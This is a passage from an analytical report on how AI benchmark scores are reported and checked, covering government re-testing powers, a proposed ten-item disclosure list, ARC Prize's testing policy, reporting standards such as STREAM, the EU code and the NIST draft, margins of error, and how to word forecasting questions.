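Companies also build public benchmarks into their own safety rules. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it noted that tracking and forecasting coding ability was part of its Preparedness Framework. A safety rule triggered by a score of 85% would have missed a perfect programmer who had not seen the answers, because the benchmark's faulty tests would have limited that programmer's score to about 84%.

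### Who can demand a re-test

A re-test can be worth paying for even when a discount would not change the decision. In the example where L is ten times C and the probability is 35%, the regulator acts and expects to lose 0.65C, because the action may turn out to be needless. A re-test that settled the question would be worth up to 0.65C, provided the safeguards stayed in place during the test. If L equaled C, it would be worth at most 0.35C.

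Governments have recently gained several ways to look inside AI companies, but most of them concern safety procedures.

| Power | Does it cover test conditions? |
|---|---|
| European Union, since August 2026 | Yes, the Commission can run its own evaluation |
| US pre-release access, under the June 2026 order | Possibly, but the details are secret |
| Outside auditors at six companies, by 31 December 2026 | Apparently not, only internal controls |
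| Illinois annual audits, from 2028 | Probably only where a company's safety framework specifies them |

The European Commission has the strongest power. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as TNW reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. It can therefore choose the test harness, the number of attempts and the elicitation method. It may do this only to check compliance when a company's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, so an inflated score on a puzzle test would not by itself justify an evaluation.

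The US order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. With that access, officials could rerun a developer's tests under conditions of their own choosing. It is unknown whether they do, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

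The administration can also act without publishing any test. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July.

Under a separate voluntary agreement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors must check.

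Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Similar laws in California and New York centre on published safety frameworks and incident reports. An Illinois auditor will therefore probably check whether a company followed its framework, and look at how it ran a benchmark only if the framework covers that.

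METR's work shows how much an outside reviewer can do without re-running tests. For its November study, METR analysed Anthropic's scores for unreleased models without requesting or receiving access to the models. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a small number of its own tests over ten business days. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR also provides technical assistance to the EU's AI Office, which could use the Commission's legal powers to order the tests that METR has had to negotiate for.

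## Reporting rules that would settle these disputes

Regulators will order re-tests of only a few models, mostly to look for dangerous abilities. For other headline claims, readers depend on what developers publish. Outsiders argued for months about o3 and Llama 4 because they had to guess at facts the developers already knew, such as which version of the model was tested.

### Ten facts to publish with a score

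A developer could fit these disclosures on one page.

| Disclosure | What to state | Dispute it would have prevented or shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact version tested, and whether customers can use it | Llama 4 Maverick's second place on Chatbot Arena |
| Harness and tools | What the software lets the model remember and run | Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% |
| Compute and cost | Hardware, time or token limits, and cost per task | o3's 25% on FrontierMath |
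| Attempts and scoring rule | Tries per task, and how they combine into a score | o3's best-of-five 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Number of items | The count, with a margin of error | Astra's shifting hallucination rate |
| Contamination checks | What the developer searched for, and what it found | Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified |
| Comparison group | Who the people were, and what they could use | GPT-4's bar exam percentile |
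| Funding and access | Who paid for the test, and who has seen the answers | OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath problems |
| Variants | How many versions or settings the developer tried | Meta's 27 private variants |
| Changes | What has changed since first publication, and why | The edits to Astra's launch post |

Reporting these facts would have ended some disputes but only shortened others. OpenAI had two scores for o3 on FrontierMath, and stating the compute behind each would have left little to argue about. DeepMind published AlphaZero's hardware in 2017, but chess programmers still could not agree on how to compare TPUs with ordinary processors. A developer can also describe its contamination checks in full and still have missed a leak.

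A model's name does not fully identify the version tested, because the settings matter too. OpenAI told Forlini it was considering withdrawing one of GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench scores, 11.5%, because the score came from a reasoning level customers could not buy.

### ARC Prize's testing policy

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* already covers most of the list. For each model, the foundation writes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning level and token limit. Models get no extra tools, such as code execution, unless the file lists them. The testing code is open source. For its first two tests, ARC Prize posts the models' outputs, running times, costs and scores on individual tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, it posts replays of the models' moves. It reports scores from the standard harness and the Provider Adapter separately and labels each one.

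The semi-private tasks are a compromise between secrecy and access, because ARC Prize has to send them to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. It requires developers to agree not to keep the data, but still expects some leakage over time, so it plans a new version of the test about once a year and tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores.

The gap between a system's public and semi-private scores is hard to interpret on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so a model should do better on the semi-private ones. But in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games. Familiarity with the public games could explain this, but so could chance or different settings. Before ARC Prize verifies an outside team's score, it checks that the team's public and semi-private scores are within 15 percentage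 points, so a system that scored 14% on the public games and zero on the semi-private games would pass this check.

An academic panel reviews the methods but does not check individual results. Its members are Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies but names all its donors. Staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it.

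ARC Prize does not let sponsors delay results. It publishes them within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. This stops a developer from hiding a poor score for a model it has released. But the policy sets no deadline for a model that the developer never releases. A company could in principle have several versions tested and release only the best, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. ARC Prize discourages this by telling developers not to use its tests as a development tool.

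The policy also caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000. Astra's twelve runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. ARC Prize published every cost but did not explain the exception. Outside teams face the same limit on running costs, so ARC Prize's rules would exclude a small team's $17,000 entry even though OpenAI's model is on the leaderboard at that price.

Enforcing the cap would have been worse because it would have kept one of the year's most informative results off the leaderboard. A better rule would accept runs regardless of cost and label those above $10,000. ARC Prize did something similar in 2024, when it reported o3's scores at two levels of compute.

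### Standards from 2025 and 2026

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), one of several broader sets of reporting rules, proposes 28 criteria for company reports on tests of chemical and biological weapons knowledge, based on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards switched on during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and how the testers recruited any human baseline. It should also state what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The criteria cover the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a bad test could still meet all of them.

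Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven by none. No report gave a full account of its elicitation. For each of its better-documented tests, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, while the Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19 for any test. All three reports predate the standard. They were among the most detailed in the industry, so the typical report was probably worse.

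A test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. The test's maker, SecureBio, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio recommended the harder one only afterwards. Until then, a forecaster reading OpenAI's report had reason to think that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

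The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

*AI Act Documents* gives the text of the safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines and with other versions and settings. They must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. When they update a report, they must add a version number, a date and an explanation of the change, which OpenAI's launch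 post for Astra lacked.

To avoid scores that are too low, the chapter also requires signatories to put at least as much effort into elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model could. It gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had for its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

But the chapter concerns large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would not cover a chess match or an exam percentile unless a company used one as evidence about those risks. The public also gets at most a summary of the full report that goes to the AI Office.

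Outsiders cannot tell from public data how well signatories comply, because much of the reporting is confidential. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the public documentation of 39 models, and signatories' models averaged 27.6 against 26.3 for the others. Signatories documented intended uses better but training data and energy use worse, perhaps because more of the other models had downloadable weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concluded that the code was too new to have changed how much companies disclosed, and that the AI Act itself requires little public disclosure.

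In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST issued a draft on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a Princeton University group asked NIST to add reliability, meaning how consistently a system succeeds.

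A network of AI testing bodies from nine governments and the EU built on the draft in July. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network tells outside evaluators to record every change they make to prompts or settings to try to improve a score, along with why they made it and what effect it had. Such a log would show readers how many variants were tried. However, the guidance excludes tests of AI agents, the kind of test that led to the argument over Astra's harness.

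*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) offers a 13-item reporting checklist, which recommends publishing the data and the harness, guarding against contamination, and reporting statistical significance and suitable baselines. The checklist is for people who build benchmarks, so a developer that quotes a score can ignore it.

Even trained readers can disagree about what a benchmark's documents disclose. For *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), two researchers made 117 separate judgements about contamination risk in nine set-ups on HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents. They agreed on 90 before discussing the rest.

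*Frontier Lag* (2026) suggests that journals reject without review any paper that doesn't state the model version, the level of capability its claims concern and, where relevant, whether the model's reasoning mode was on. These details would add about two sentences to a paper.

| Standard | Who it is for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers reporting chemical and biological tests | Its checklist has no item on funding or later changes |
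| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories with the most advanced models | The full reports are confidential |
| NIST draft | Anyone running automated benchmarks | Voluntary |
| International network's guidance | Outside evaluators | Excludes AI agents |
| Agent benchmark checklist | Benchmark makers | Does not bind developers who quote scores |
| *Frontier Lag* proposal | Academic authors | Journals would have to adopt it |

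*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest measurement of reporting practice, gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the token limit was missing for 95.6%. The token limit may have held down o3's score on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI later raised the limit tenfold.

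Developers disclosed less about their test settings than outside testers did. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none. These figures may understate disclosure, since some records come from leaderboards and the original documents may contain more detail.

Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, the scores in 94 of 181 groups differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for.

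### AlphaZero and Astra on the same form

This table applies the ten disclosures to two headline claims as they stood at launch: AlphaZero's 100-game match and Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

| Disclosure | AlphaZero, December 2017 | Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Published; AlphaZero was not for sale | Published; on sale the same day |
| Harness and tools | Missing: whether Stockfish had an opening book or endgame tables | Published, with a label |
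| Compute and cost | Chips, memory and time published; cost missing | Published: $18,817 |
| Attempts and scoring rule | Published | Published: one run per setting |
| Number of items | 100 games; margin of error missing | 55 games; margin of error missing |
| Contamination checks | Not needed, as AlphaZero learned from its own games | Published: semi-private games |
| Comparison group | Published: Stockfish 8, a year old | Human group published; Sol's score in the same harness missing |
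| Funding and access | DeepMind ran both sides; 90 game records missing | ARC Prize ran the test and names its donors |
| Variants | Missing | Twelve runs published; OpenAI's internal trials missing |
| Changes | None yet | Missing: a note that the press draft had said 98.6% |

DeepMind disclosed more in 2017 than its critics sometimes implied. They could object to the one-minute limit and the 1 GB hash table within days only because the preprint listed both. A developer that hides its settings may escape such criticism, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that a claim is sound.

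Astra's column is fuller mainly because an outside organisation ran the test. OpenAI measured Astra's hallucination rate itself, and readers could not tell how precise that number was. The missing score for Sol was most harmful on ARC-AGI-3, because people substituted a score from the other harness.

### Trade secrets, leaks and cost

Most of these facts, such as the number of test questions or attempts, would not help competitors, though companies can reasonably object that some would. A company that wants to hide exactly how many variants it tried could say "more than ten", which is nearly as useful as the exact number because the expected gain from luck grows slowly as more variants are tried.

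Compute is more sensitive to report, especially for unreleased models. For a model on sale, the retail cost is enough. An unreleased model has no price, so its developer should report the number of tokens. ARC Prize's estimate of the cost of one o3 run changed tenfold while the token count stayed the same.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing facts that really are dangerous or secret to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that body's statement in the public report. This protects the secret, but readers must trust the reviewer. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, tries to earn that trust. It says it follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard in every assessment and has published reports independently of the developers whose models it tested.

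Few of the ten disclosures require publishing the test questions, which would spoil the test. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example question preserves much of the benefit of secrecy while giving readers some idea of the test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested memory or planning.

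Some testers keep all their questions hidden. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. Secret tests need an outside auditor who can see the questions, because secrecy makes faults harder to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro within days because its tasks were public, while Epoch AI took until a year and a half after FrontierMath's launch to announce fatal errors in about a third of its mostly private problems.

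Most of the disclosures cost almost nothing because the developer already has the information, but repeated runs are expensive. Astra's twelve runs cost about $358,500 at retail prices, and running the best setting ten times would have cost about $188,000.

Evaluators can estimate a rough margin of error from one run. The standard error for right-or-wrong items, √(p(1 − p) / n), is an upper limit when equally weighted items earn partial credit. For Astra's standard score, that limit is √(0.627 × 0.373 / 55), or 6.5 points, so the 95% margin is at most about 13 points either way. This margin accounts for chance in the choice of games but not for differences between runs. Astra's 55-point lead over Sol is far larger than the margin, but the 3.4-point gap between Astra's two highest effort levels could easily be chance.

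NIST has also applied generalised linear mixed models, a type of statistical model, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. If developers publish the score for each item, others can do such calculations.

### Headlines that ignore footnotes

Good disclosure does not guarantee accurate headlines. ARC Prize labelled both of Astra's scores on launch day, and the misleading comparison with Sol still spread. But because of the labels, reporters such as Buntz could get the story right that day, and others could correct the comparison later. After the o3 announcement, by contrast, readers who suspected a problem had to wait four months for an independent score.

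Labels work better when they appear beside the score. ARC Prize could put the two harnesses in separate columns on its results page, which now mixes them. It could also name the harness on the badge it lets developers display beside verified scores. Reuel and colleagues take a similar approach for readers who are not researchers. Their site reports a missing setting in a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

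The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the site, has also written a guide for reporters. *Evaluation Cards for Journalists* advises them to say who measured a score, give its date, and check that two scores come from the same questions and scoring rule before writing that one model beats another. If a developer has published no safety score, a reporter should write that nobody reported one, not that the model failed.

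A story can follow this advice and still be short. A reporter could have written, "GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. With OpenAI's own memory features it scored 99.9%, ARC Prize found." A reporter covering GPT-4 could have left out the percentile and written that the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, 28 points above the most common pass mark.

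### Writing forecasting questions

Writers of forecasting questions need to specify the same details before anyone knows the answer. The number of attempts alone can decide the outcome. GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath with one attempt at each problem and 43% with eight, so a question about whether it would reach 40% that didn't specify the number of attempts would have had two defensible answers.

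A question about ARC-AGI-3 could read:

> Will a model score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by 30 June 2027? The question resolves as yes if ARC Prize publishes such a score by 31 July 2027 for a model that was on sale by 30 June. The score must come from the semi-private games in the standard harness, with one attempt at each game. Any reasoning effort and cost are allowed. If ARC Prize changes the games or the harness, only scores from the version in use on 1 January 2027 count.

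The extra month allows for the 30 days ARC Prize can take to publish a result. Without it, a model released in late June might pass the threshold and still not count. The cost clause prevents disputes over the $10,000 cap. The last clause covers changes like the corrected version of FrontierMath, on which o3's score more than tripled.

Question writers should only set conditions that someone will be able to check. AI Digest's survey set a cost limit for FrontierMath scores, but OpenAI had not published the cost of o3's scores, so the organisers had to guess which one met the limit. A rule that excluded every score without full disclosure would have a similar flaw. Few developers publish even their basic settings, so the rule could exclude almost every score and resolve the question as no, however good the models were.
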